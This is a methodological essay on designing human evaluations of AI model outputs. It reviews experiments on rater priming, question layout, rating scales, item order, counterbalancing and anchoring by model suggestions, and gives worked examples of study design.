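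Descriptions of a system seem to matter most when people judge something whose quality is hard to check, such as advice, and less when they get direct feedback, as they do when clicking on targets. Most evaluations of machine-learning outputs involve the first kind of judgment. Leaving out the description doesn't make raters neutral, because they may already expect a lot from anything called AI. A team can protect a comparison between models by giving every rater the same plain description and hiding which model wrote each output, but the absolute scores will still reflect what raters expect of AI in general.

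### What raters don't need to know

The experiments on false descriptions had to deceive people to test the descriptions' effect, but an evaluation of real outputs rarely needs deception. Raters can do their job without knowing which model wrote an answer, who built it, how it scored last time, how accurate it is said to be or what result the team hopes for. A stated accuracy may lead raters to expect good or bad answers before they have read any. The team can say openly that it is withholding some details: "We will tell you which systems wrote these answers when you have finished." It can also tell raters that some items check for consistency, without identifying those items.

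Raters need to know anything that might affect their decision to take part, such as how long the work takes, what it pays, what the team records, and whether they will read hateful or distressing text. Whether they need to know that a computer wrote the answers is a harder question. If they would assume that a teacher wrote the answers, saying nothing misleads them. A sentence such as "Computer programs wrote some of these answers" does little harm if everyone reads it.

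If a study does require deception, Kloft and colleagues' procedure is a good starting point. An ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers revealed the deception afterwards, asked for consent again, and checked whether participants had believed the story.

### Questions that affect other questions

Raters who first answer specific questions learn what to look for, which can change how they answer a general one. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score chatbot answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and unreasonable refusals, before giving an overall score. The second group's overall scores correlated more strongly than the first group's with almost every kind of error.

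The researchers attribute this to priming, but some of the increase would probably have appeared without it. Only the checklist group marked errors, so its scores were compared with its own marks, while the other group's scores were compared with marks made by other people. A rater who thinks an answer contains a mistake will tend to tick the box and lower the score, even if the checklist doesn't influence her. A better test would compare both groups' scores with error marks from a third group.

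The checklist moved no model's average score by more than 0.13 points, but this was enough to put MPT 30B ahead of Falcon 40B, which had led without the checklist. Answers written by people fell from third place to last. In the researchers' second experiment, with 1,500 new answers and a slightly different set of models, the order stayed essentially the same. They don't report a significance test for these rankings, so this is weak evidence that a checklist can change which model ranks first.

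A rater's general impression of an output can also affect their answers to specific questions. Hosking and colleagues told raters to judge each kind of error separately, and sometimes showed them an answer the model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and internal contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt.

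The instructions also asked raters to check facts using Wikipedia or Google, but many apparently didn't. Raters reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3% of the sample they checked themselves. When the model was told to sound authoritative, raters reported errors in 2.2% of answers and the researchers in 24.6%. The researchers admit that they are not a perfectly unbiased standard, but the gap is too large for a team to rely on a yes-or-no question about accuracy.

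The best order depends on what the overall score is for. A team should ask for the overall score before drawing attention to particular faults if it wants to know how much people like an answer, but put the checks first if it wants a considered verdict. Using separate groups gives both but costs more. Hosking and colleagues paid 30 pence for each pair of answers with overall scores and 60 pence for each pair with error checks.

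### One screen or several

The layout of the questions can matter as much as their wording. Beck and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Raters found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) cite these results in *Annotation Sensitivity* and say the opposite happened when the order was switched. The figures don't support this, because raters found offensive language in 33.8% of tweets when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second.

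Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, with 917 raters and 3,000 tweets. They randomly assigned each rater to one of five layouts and collected three judgments of every tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
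| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Raters used both labels least when they saw them on one screen. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the labels side by side may have made them think harder about the difference. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The hate speech button always came first on that screen, and the researchers say they should have included a version with the buttons reversed.

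Order effects were clearer when the labels were split into two batches. Raters found offensive language in 59.0% of tweets when they looked for it in the first batch and 54.4% in the second, perhaps because they were tired by then. Order made little difference when each tweet had two screens. The researchers report that the difference between 29.6% and 28.2% for hate speech is highly significant (t = 5.93), but a simple comparison of the percentages gives a t of only about 2. Allowing for many judgments from the same person would usually lower it further.

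These differences carried over to models trained on the labels. The researchers trained a language model called BERT on the labels from each layout and tested all five versions on labels pooled from every layout. The version trained on one-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77.2% for offensive language, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on offensive tweets and on inoffensive ones.)

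Nobody knows the true percentage of offensive tweets, so these results don't show which layout is best. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts in the same project. This complicates the analysis, but it stops the results from depending entirely on one arbitrary choice and lets the team measure how much the choice matters.

### Criteria that change as people read

Raters may also change their criteria as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift. They watched practitioners grade language model outputs and found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but also work out their criteria by grading. Some criteria only occurred to people after they saw a particular output.

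Criteria drift differs from contrast because it changes which qualities the rater judges. Suppose a rater scores ten physics explanations for clarity and then reads one that is clear but uses the wrong units. If she starts checking units, her later scores measure something her earlier ones did not. She may well be judging better, so forcing her to keep her first criteria would be a poor remedy.

A team can let raters' criteria drift before the main study begins. A few raters score a pilot set and discuss what they noticed, and the team then writes the criteria down and keeps them fixed for the main study. The pilot set has to include outputs from every model in the comparison, or the criteria will cover some models' faults better than others'. If an important new criterion appears later, the team should apply it to all the items, including those already scored. That can be expensive, but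 otherwise an item's position in the rating order partly determines which standard it has to meet.

### Choosing a scale

A Likert scale, with perhaps five or seven ordered options, is quick and familiar. Its main weakness is that people use it differently. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, cite earlier work by Belz and Kow showing that some raters avoid the ends of the scale. The scale is also coarse, so a small shift in opinion may leave the answer unchanged.

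A slider records finer differences, but the handle's starting position can influence the answer, as it may have done in the scatterplot studies. Hiding the handle until the rater clicks avoids this problem, though marked numbers or labels could still attract answers.

In magnitude estimation, the rater can give any number, usually in proportion to a reference. If the reference is scored 100, an answer twice as readable gets 200. Santhanam and colleagues cite a study by Novikova and colleagues in which this method made raters more consistent than a Likert scale did. It is also harder for raters, since few people are used to judging whether one paragraph is twice as readable as another.

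Side-by-side choice removes differences in how raters use a scale, but it doesn't show whether either answer is good, and it may exaggerate small differences. People tend to pay more attention to the differences between options when they see them together, which psychologists call distinction bias. Someone who uses a chatbot normally sees one answer and might never notice those differences. Raters may also favour the left or the right, so each model should appear equally often on both sides. A team can measure this preference by showing some pairs again with the sides swapped.

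As a compromise, Hosking and colleagues showed raters two answers to the same prompt and had them score each separately. This gives raters a point of comparison and still records whether both answers are poor, but a strong answer may lower the score of the one beside it.

Side-by-side choice is usually the best way to decide which of two models is better, but a team needs an absolute scale with clear labels to decide whether a model is good enough to use.

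### Examples that explain and examples that bias

Raters can't use an absolute scale consistently unless they know what its points mean, and a worked example is often the easiest way to tell them. But the example can also pull their ratings towards its own score. Santhanam and colleagues' experiment shows how hard these two effects are to separate. They asked 77 workers on Mechanical Turk to rate the readability and coherence of chatbot responses by magnitude estimation. Some workers saw a reference response with a score of 100 for both qualities. Some rated both qualities on one screen, while others rated them on separate screens.

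| Layout | Measure | No reference | Reference worth 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One screen | Average rating | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| One screen | Consistency, readability | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| One screen | Consistency, coherence | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Separate screens | Average rating | 61.3 | 69.0 |
| Separate screens | Consistency, readability | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Separate screens | Consistency, coherence | 0.15 | 0.73 |

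Consistency here is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings have little in common. The reference raised the average rating in both layouts and raised consistency in three of the four comparisons. The researchers attribute the higher ratings to anchoring and suggest it may also explain the greater consistency.

However, the higher ratings may not be biased. Workers without a reference had to invent their own scale, so their average of 59 isn't a correct value to measure the others against. The researchers also presented the text and the number together, so, as they acknowledge, they can't tell which caused the effect. They averaged each worker's ratings over the whole task, so the published averages don't show whether the reference changed which chatbot did best. Each group had only about 20 workers.

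A team could separate the two effects by showing half its raters an excellent reference and the other half a mediocre one, both labelled 100. If raters use the text to set the scale, they should give higher scores alongside the mediocre reference, because more answers match or beat it. If they are mainly drawn to the number, the two groups' scores should be similar.

An example on a seven-point scale helps if it shows raters how much a relevant quality should count, but it biases them if it leads them to reward an irrelevant feature, such as length or tone. To test for this bias, a team can write two sets of examples that deserve the same scores, one with long explanations and one with short ones, and randomly assign each rater to one set. If raters who saw the long examples score long explanations higher than the other raters do, the examples have led them to reward length.

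A good example in Kern and colleagues' tutorial shows a tweet that criticises a sports team's racist name. The tutorial explains that the tweet repeats a hateful term but makes an anti-racist point, so raters should label it offensive but not hate speech. As intended, this changes how raters label similar tweets. It settles a case that the definition leaves open, and the explanation helps raters apply the rule to tweets that look quite different. Examples should also cover the whole scale, since in the scatterplot studies one clear case from each end may have been enough to give two groups the same scale.

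### A rating form, rewritten

Suppose a team wants to compare an old and a new version of a model that explains school physics problems. It wants to know how helpful readers find each explanation and how many mistakes each one contains. The table goes through the team's draft form from top to bottom.

| Draft | Revision | Reason | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "You will compare our advanced new AI tutor with the old one." | "You will rate explanations of physics problems. Computer programs wrote them. We will tell you which ones at the end." | Praise for one model may raise its scores. | The team has to follow up with raters, who still bring their own expectations of AI. |
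| "The old tutor averaged 5 out of 7." | Delete the line. | The number is a plausible answer to the rater's own question, so it is a strong anchor. | Raters know less about what is typical. |
| "This explanation is a perfect 7," with a long text by the new tutor | Examples worth 1, 4 and 7, on other problems and of varied length, each with a reason | A single example makes one model's style the standard. | The team has to write and test the examples, which will still influence scores. |
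| "Use whatever criteria you like." | "How well would this help a 15-year-old solve a similar problem?" | Raters' own criteria differ and may change as they read. | Raters may care about something the team overlooked, so the form needs a comment box. |
| "Did you notice any mistakes?" before the overall score | The overall score first, and questions about mistakes on the next screen | Looking for mistakes may change the impression that the team wants to measure. | Raters may miss a serious mistake when they give the score, and the score may affect their later answers. |
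| A slider that starts at 5 | Seven buttons, none of them selected | The starting position suggests an answer. | Scores are coarser. |
| "Tick all that apply: wrong, incomplete, unclear." | A separate yes-or-no question for each fault | Raters may tick one box and move on. | The form takes longer, and a higher count of faults may not be more accurate. |
| "Is the physics correct?" | "Copy the claim most likely to be wrong, check it, and name your source. Is it correct?" | Raters often accept confident statements without checking. | This is slow, and mistakes in other claims may escape notice. |
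| "Is the new tutor's explanation (right) better?" | "Which explanation would help more: left, right or no difference?" with the sides assigned at random | The draft names the new model, always puts it on the right and hints at the answer. | Some raters will choose "no difference" to avoid a hard decision. |

The team can't directly compare scores from the revised form with scores collected using the draft. If it needs to keep the old results, it should randomly assign some of the new raters to the draft form and have them judge the same explanations as everyone else. The difference between the two groups' average scores then estimates how much the revision changed the scores.

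## Setting the order of the items

Once the form is ready, the study team has to decide the order in which raters will see the items. A model's early successes or failures may affect a rater's opinion of it for the rest of the session, though this effect is disputed. Each item may also affect the score of the next.

### First impressions of a model

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, gave students a tool that searches cooking videos for actions, objects and places. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff in 30 videos had followed nine rules, such as a limit on how often they could use pineapples. Four rules involved things the tool's model recognised well, four involved things it often missed or confused, and the one in the middle was an attention check. The researchers randomly assigned each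 student to start with either the four rules that showed the model's strengths or the four that showed its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, including the video segments behind each search result.

The researchers excluded six people who failed the attention check and analysed the other 110. Students who saw the model's weaknesses first got fewer rules wrong. The difference, calculated from the published statistics, was about half a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. These students later underestimated the model's accuracy on what it recognised well, and they were less sure of their estimates. Explanations didn't detectably reduce either effect. They made students more confident in predicting the model's output, but students with and without explanations got only 60% of those predictions right (guessing would give 50%).

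Nourani and colleagues conclude that early successes led students to rely too much on the model. Students who saw the model's strengths first did report using the explanations more, but the number of searches logged did not differ between the two groups.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, argue that this task differs too much from how people ordinarily correct a model's explanations. They showed participants blurred photographs with a box marking where a fictitious model had supposedly found a face, and gave them six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

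In their first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and the model's box was right in 60% of them. The model's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. Participants' own accuracy, measured by how much of the correct area their final box covered, was 0.76 in the first two groups and 0.75 in the third. The only clear order effect was on difficult photographs where the model's box was wrong. There, the overlap between the participant's box and the model's was 0.19 in the improving group and 0.24 in the other two. All three groups gave nearly the same ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness.

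In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone they were updating the model, and gave all three groups the same second session, with 60% of the boxes right. Agreement with the model in that session was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, with no detectable difference between the groups. Participants' accuracy on wrong boxes was 0.68 after the worst first session and 0.70 after the best, a tiny difference in the opposite direction to the one Nourani and colleagues found.

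In the largest experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Everyone saw the same three tables first, but the suggested figures for these were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven suggestions, four wrong and three right, were the same for everyone. The early suggestions made no meaningful difference to how accurately people judged the later ones, how many errors they missed or how many correct figures they rejected.

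Beck and colleagues also varied the workload and the pay. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. The net effect on accuracy is unclear. Raw accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, but the regression showed no change. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect.

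Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants surveyed at least a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. The survey can't show that the attitude caused the errors, but it is a reason to assign raters to orders at random. If a team recruits raters for one order on Monday and for the other on Friday, the two groups may contain different kinds of people.

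### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | People | Early difference | Judgments compared | Effect of early errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nourani and colleagues | 110 | Rules about weaknesses or about strengths | All the rules | Fewer wrong answers |
| Pesenti and colleagues, one session | 359 | Model 40% or 80% right in the first half | All 40 photographs | Slightly less agreement with wrong boxes on difficult photographs |
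| Pesenti and colleagues, two sessions | 354 | Model 40% or 80% right in the first session | The second session, the same for everyone | No difference in agreement |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 | Three wrong or three right suggestions | The last seven tables, the same for everyone | No meaningful difference |

The most likely explanation is the choice of which judgments to compare (fourth column). In the two experiments that found an effect on behaviour, the researchers compared all the judgments, including those meant to create the first impression. Students who met the model's weaknesses early worked on those rules while still fresh, and the others reached them near the end of a 20-minute task. If people take more care at the start, the first group will make fewer mistakes whatever it thinks of the model. Beck's participants did spend longer on the early tables, 71 seconds each compared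 with 48 for the rest.

The one-session photograph experiment has the same problem. The improving group saw 12 of its 16 wrong boxes in the first half, while the worsening group saw only four. The improving group might therefore have agreed with fewer wrong boxes because people take more care early in a session, rather than because early errors made them distrust the system. When the researchers gave everyone the same later items, the effect on agreement and corrections disappeared. This explanation is an inference from the designs, and testing it would take an experiment like Nourani's with a few extra rules that everyone checks last.

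It doesn't explain why students underestimated the model's strengths, since they all answered those questions at the end. The choice of outcome may matter here, because Nourani and colleagues asked about particular objects and actions, whereas Pesenti and colleagues asked four general questions about accuracy and trust. A bad start could lower people's opinion of specific abilities without changing what they do. The result could also be a fluke, because it is one of about a dozen outcomes and its p-value is just above 0.01.

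Nourani's estimate may be large because the study was small, and small studies often exaggerate effects. Sample size doesn't explain why Beck and colleagues found no effect, since with 2,784 people they would very probably have detected a difference of 0.15 standard deviations.

The freedom to explore is a more promising explanation. Nourani's students chose what to search for and which videos to watch, so a student who distrusted the model could look at more of the footage. Participants in the other experiments had everything they needed on one screen. The equal number of searches counts against this idea, but a distrustful student might have watched more videos without searching more.

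Ambiguity may also play a part, since the effect in the photograph task appeared only on difficult images. Beck's tables also varied in difficulty. People caught 82% of digit-copying errors but only 31% of errors that required applying the reporting rules. The results average over all seven tables, which would dilute an effect limited to the hard ones. Difficulty could also have weakened the experiment because nobody told participants which suggestions were wrong, so a person who missed all three early errors had no reason to distrust the AI.

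*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, a later article by Nourani, Roy and colleagues, appears to report the same experiment again, so it doesn't count as a replication. It does cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a model and later errors reduced it only temporarily. However, Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues that found no order effect on trust over several sessions.

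A first impression probably has little effect on how raters judge separate items when they can see the evidence for each one. It could matter more when raters explore a tool freely or judge the model as a whole. Varying the order takes little effort in either case.

### How one item affects the next

Effects between neighbouring items are better documented, but their direction varies. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) used lagged regressions to test whether a rater's previous answer predicts the next one, controlling for the correct answer.

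In two tasks with only two possible answers, raters tended to alternate between them. When reasonably accurate raters judged which of two events happened first, their odds of giving an answer were about 43% lower if they had just given that answer than if they had just given the other one. When the question was whether one sentence followed from another, the odds were about 16% lower. This could be a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of identical answers to end.

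Raters who scored translations on a 100-point slider tended to score each item closer to the one before it. When the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next score rose by 0.03 standard deviations among good raters and by 0.19 among raters whose work had failed quality checks. Among good raters, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third. Mathur and colleagues suggest that raters were still working out how to use the scale at first. If so, a team can reduce the effect by starting with a few practice items and discarding those scores.

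Search-engine researchers have found a contrast effect in how people judge the relevance of documents. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013), people who had first judged poor documents tended to give later ones higher scores, according to the summary in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024). This is called threshold priming, because the early documents set the threshold for what counts as relevant.

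In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), one rater felt that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next text as more objective. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a run of similar items can change what raters look for.

The translation and relevance results don't necessarily conflict. As in the scatterplot studies, ratings shifted toward the item immediately before and away from items seen earlier. A team therefore can't assume that a good item will always raise, or always lower, the rating of the next one.

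An item's position in a batch can affect how raters judge it, even when the neighbouring items don't. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the tweets that Kern and colleagues had used to compare five layouts. Raters were 2.8 percentage points less likely to find hate speech in the fiftieth tweet of a batch than in the first, and 4.5 points less likely to find offensive language. The researchers suspect fatigue or boredom, but they couldn't test this properly because everyone who rated a batch saw its tweets in the same order.

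### Why one random order is not enough

A team can shuffle the items once and give every rater the same list, or reshuffle them for each rater. People describe both as random order, but only reshuffling for each rater stops the sequence from distorting the scores of individual items.

Suppose explanation twelve in the physics study comes straight after a terrible one, and the contrast tends to add 0.3 points to its score. If all forty raters see this order, its average score is 0.3 points too high. Recruiting more raters helps average out their individual errors but not this shared one, so the estimate becomes more precise but stays 0.3 points too high.

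If each rater sees the items in a different order, some see explanation twelve after a poor explanation and others after a good one. If shifts of +0.3 and −0.3 points are equally likely, the average shift across forty raters would typically be about 0.3/√40 = 0.05 points, in either direction. The order effect becomes random error, which adding raters reduces.

Averaging scores may remove only part of an order effect when all the raters saw the items in the same order. When Mathur and colleagues used one rater's score for each translation, those that followed a high-scoring translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of fifteen raters who had seen the same order reduced the gap only to 0.12. The regression estimate for translations may therefore be too low, because it used these raters' average, which still contained some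 of the order effect, as the correct score.

A single shuffle gives some protection when a team only wants average scores for whole models, because over hundreds of items each model's answers will follow good and bad answers about equally often. Mathur and colleagues therefore don't expect the effect to have changed the ranking of translation systems much. But the scores of individual translations are still biased, which matters if a team uses them to find the worst failures or to train an automatic metric. Someone could also exploit a shared order by always placing a rival's answers after bad ones.

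Another reason for caution about the photograph experiments is that Pesenti and colleagues shuffled the images once for each group. A difference as small as 0.05 could therefore come from the sequence a group happened to see.

Giving each rater a separate random order also spreads the effect of fatigue across the items. With thirty items and forty raters, an item's average position will usually be within one or two places of the middle. Fatigue may still lower all the scores, but by about the same amount. The software has to save every order so that order effects can be checked later. In the emissions experiment, it shuffled the last seven tables for each person but didn't record their order, so Beck and colleagues couldn't check for order effects among them.

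In some labelling projects, the model determines the order of the items. In active learning, it usually selects the items it is least certain of, because those labels will improve it most. Raters may then see a run of its least certain predictions. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, compared five ways of choosing 25 training images. People who saw only images on which the model was confident changed fewer of its labels and trusted it more. That result concerns which images people saw. The researchers conclude more tentatively that ordering images from low to high confidence, or the reverse, may anchor trust.

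A planned order can be useful for training raters. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mistakes, which people make because they haven't learned a category, from slips, which they make even though they know it. Showing enough examples of a category early on should prevent mistakes. Avoiding long runs of one category should prevent slips, because raters too easily think of a label they have just used many times. Once the training is over, however, a team comparing models should return to separate random orders.

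### Balancing the order of several models

A random order can put more of one model's explanations early in the session, especially in a small study. Blocking prevents this. For two models and thirty explanations, a team can divide the session into five blocks of six, put three explanations from each model in every block, and shuffle within the blocks. Rater fatigue then affects both models' ratings nearly equally.

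Mixing the models like this doesn't work if raters have to become familiar with each one before judging it, for instance by using it for twenty minutes. They then have to finish with one model before starting the next, and the team has to counterbalance the order. Four models have 24 possible orders, but four well-chosen orders are often enough.

| Group of raters | Simple Latin square | Williams design |
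| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

In a Latin square, every model appears once in each position. This balances the effects of fatigue and practice, but not necessarily the effect of which model came just before. Take the simple square for four models, with the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. B comes straight after A in three of the four orders and never straight after C or D. If A's outputs are so bad that they make the next model look better, only B benefits.

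A Williams design is a Latin square, or a pair of them, in which every model also comes straight after every other model equally often. In the table, for example, A comes straight after B, C and D once each. The design needs as many orders as there are models if that number is even, and generally twice as many if it is odd, so three models need six orders and five need ten. The groups of raters should be the same size, and the team should check the balance again if raters drop out.

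Williams designs balance only the effect of the immediately preceding model. In the design above, C never comes two places after A, so an influence that lasts through two models could still distort the comparison.

The team also has to rotate the problems. A rater who reads four explanations of the same problem will probably understand the last one better because of the other three. To avoid this, the team can divide the problems into four sets and give each rater a different set with each model. Across raters, every set should appear equally often with every model and in every position.

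### Two models in two orders

Suppose a team compares an old model, A, with a new one, B. Half the raters use A first, and the other half use B first. The table gives invented average scores on a seven-point scale.

| Group | First score | Second score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A then B | A: 5.0 | B: 5.6 |
| B then A | B: 5.3 | A: 5.3 |

If the team had run only the first group, it would have reported that B was 0.6 points better, whereas the second group's results alone would have suggested no difference.

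Let d be B's real advantage and p the amount that any model gains by coming second. In the first group, B comes second, so its lead is d + p = 0.6. In the second group, A comes second, so B's lead is d − p = 0. Adding the equations gives 2d = 0.6, and subtracting them gives 2p = 0.6. B is therefore 0.3 points better, and coming second adds 0.3 points to a model's score.

This calculation assumes that A affects B's score as much as B affects A's. Let a be the carryover from A to B, and b the carryover from B to A. B's lead is now d + p + a in the first group and d − p − b in the second. The average of the two is d + (a − b)/2, so unequal carryovers bias the estimate by half their difference.

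For example, A might be so long-winded that raters give B an extra 0.4 points out of relief, while B has no effect on A's score. B's score in the first group would rise from 5.6 to 6.0, and its lead would be 1.0 in that group and 0 in the other. The team would estimate an advantage of 0.5, although the real one is 0.3. Recruiting more raters for the same two orders wouldn't remove this error.

The original table could also be hiding unequal carryover. Suppose B is really only 0.1 better, coming second adds 0.1, relief after A adds 0.4 to B's score, and the second group happens to be 0.2 points more generous:

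- B after A scores 5.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 5.6.
- B in first place scores 5.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 5.3.
- A after B scores 5.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 5.3.

These are exactly the averages in the table, but the real advantage is a third of the estimate. The team can't determine from the scores alone which account is correct. Random assignment makes a large difference in generosity unlikely between big groups, but not between groups of ten.

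The team can also compare only the first scores, since no earlier model could have affected them. In the example with the long-winded model, the first scores give the correct advantage of 0.3, and the gap between this and the two-order estimate of 0.5 is a warning sign of unequal carryover. But this method compares scores from different people, so it is much less precise. The statistician Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that testing for carryover, and using only the first scores if the test finds any, produces too many false positives. It is better to decide before the study whether unequal carryover is likely and choose a design accordingly.

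### Washout periods and separate groups

Drug trials often include a washout period between two treatments so that the first drug can leave the body. A study team can similarly give raters a break, an unrelated task or a second session on another day. This may reduce fatigue, irritation or the memory of a recent score, but nobody has established how long the gap should be for ratings of model outputs.

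Gailit and colleagues invited their three raters to score 250 texts again after four months, and two of them did. Both recognised some of the texts, but neither remembered the earlier scores. A much shorter gap might also have been enough for these two raters to forget their scores.

Telling people that the model has changed may also help. After the supposed update in the photograph experiment, people agreed with the model about equally often whatever they had seen in the first session. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants reset their expectations. But every group received the message, so the experiment can't show whether it made a difference. Seeing forty new photographs might have been enough on its own to replace the old impression.

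A washout period of any length is unlikely to remove what a rater has learned. A person who has read a good explanation of momentum can't judge the next one as a beginner would. In the lending experiment by Bauer and colleagues, explanations continued to affect decisions after disappearing from the screen. The same problem arises if one condition reveals the correct answers or teaches raters to spot a particular fault. In these cases the team should assign each rater to only one condition.

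Using a separate group of raters for each model takes more people than having every rater judge both. When each rater judges both models, comparing that rater's two scores removes much of the difference between generous and strict raters. To get the same precision from separate groups, the team needs 2/(1 − r) times as many raters, where r is the correlation between a rater's scores for the two models. If r is 0.5, the team needs 160 raters instead of 40. Each rater does half the work, so the total number of ratings only doubles.

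Having a separate group rate each model can also hide a real difference between the models, because raters judge each explanation partly by the others they have seen. The team can reduce this problem by first showing both groups the same few examples from across the scale. It can also include some identical items later in both sets. If the groups score those items differently, they are probably using the scale differently, so the team shouldn't treat the gap between their average scores as the difference between the models.

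## Deciding when raters see the model's answer

A model's answer can influence a rater, just as an earlier item can. The study team has to plan for this whenever raters answer the same question as the model, such as whether a tweet is offensive or what an X-ray shows. Raters who score a model's explanation have to read it, but even they can solve the problem themselves first.

| Procedure | What the rater does | What the team can measure |
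| --- | --- | --- |
| Never shown | Answers alone | How good the model is, or how good the person is |
| Judge first | Records an answer, sees the model's answer, then may revise | All three: the model and the person from the first answers, the pair from the final ones |
| Answer first | Sees the item and the model's answer together | How well the two work together |
| Pre-filled | Confirms or corrects the model's answer | How well the two work together when the tool fills in the answer |

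To evaluate the model, the team needs reference answers from people the model hasn't influenced. The first answers in a judge-first study come close, but raters who see the model's answer after every item may gradually learn how the model applies a category and start applying it the same way to later items. The team can avoid this by collecting all the first answers before showing raters any of the model's.

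To measure how accurate raters are, alone or with the model's help, the team needs correct answers from a source other than the rater or the model, such as a panel of experts or a laboratory test.

### An experiment with suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how suggestions from a model change people's labels. In its preregistered experiment, 410 raters recruited online produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination decisions. Raters could apply any of 20 labels to a quote, such as "family and friends" or "mistrust or skepticism". Five raters labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

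Each rater worked under one of four conditions:

- no suggestions
- a list of suggested labels below the quote
- the same list, with a heading that named AI as the source
- the suggested labels already highlighted among the answer options

GPT-4 produced the suggestions. The researchers repeated the second condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1, and again with quotes and labels from a set of conversations in Boston.

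The table shows what share of GPT-4's suggested labels the raters also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of presenting suggestions.

| Raters who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% |

Raters accepted most suggestions however they were presented, so telling people that a label comes from AI offers little protection. Raters unanimously accepted the largest share of suggestions, 38%, when the labels were highlighted in advance. They accepted Llama's suggestions less often, with a majority accepting 65% of them. Disagreeing with a pre-filled answer also takes more work than agreeing with it, and in the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter a correction.

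The suggestions changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations. Raters working alone found "basing decisions on data" in only 4 quotes, which made it the rarest personal motive for health decisions. Raters who saw the list of suggestions found it in 19, which tied it for second place. GPT-4 had applied the label to only 12 quotes, so raters must have added it to some quotes without a suggestion from the model. Perhaps seeing the label suggested for one quote led raters to look for it in others, but the experiment didn't test this.

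Raters took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per annotation, compared with 54 seconds without them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the assisted raters also had to say how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted raters reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of both the task and the community, but they did not do detectably better on hidden test questions. Those questions were easy ones on which nearly everyone had agreed in a pilot, so they could detect only a serious loss of attention.

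The researchers then scored each model against the raters' labels using F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. Against the labels of unassisted raters, GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44. Against the labels of raters who had seen its suggestions, each model scored 0.79. On one label, "health education and support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76, though its answers were the same.

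The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. With 20 labels to consider, raters working alone may have missed some that GPT-4 correctly identified. The community workers who wrote the list of labels had also labelled quotes from these conversations, and comparing both groups' labels with theirs might have shown which group agreed with them more. But the score of 0.79 doesn't reliably measure the model, because nobody can tell how much of it comes from raters copying the answers they were supposed to test.

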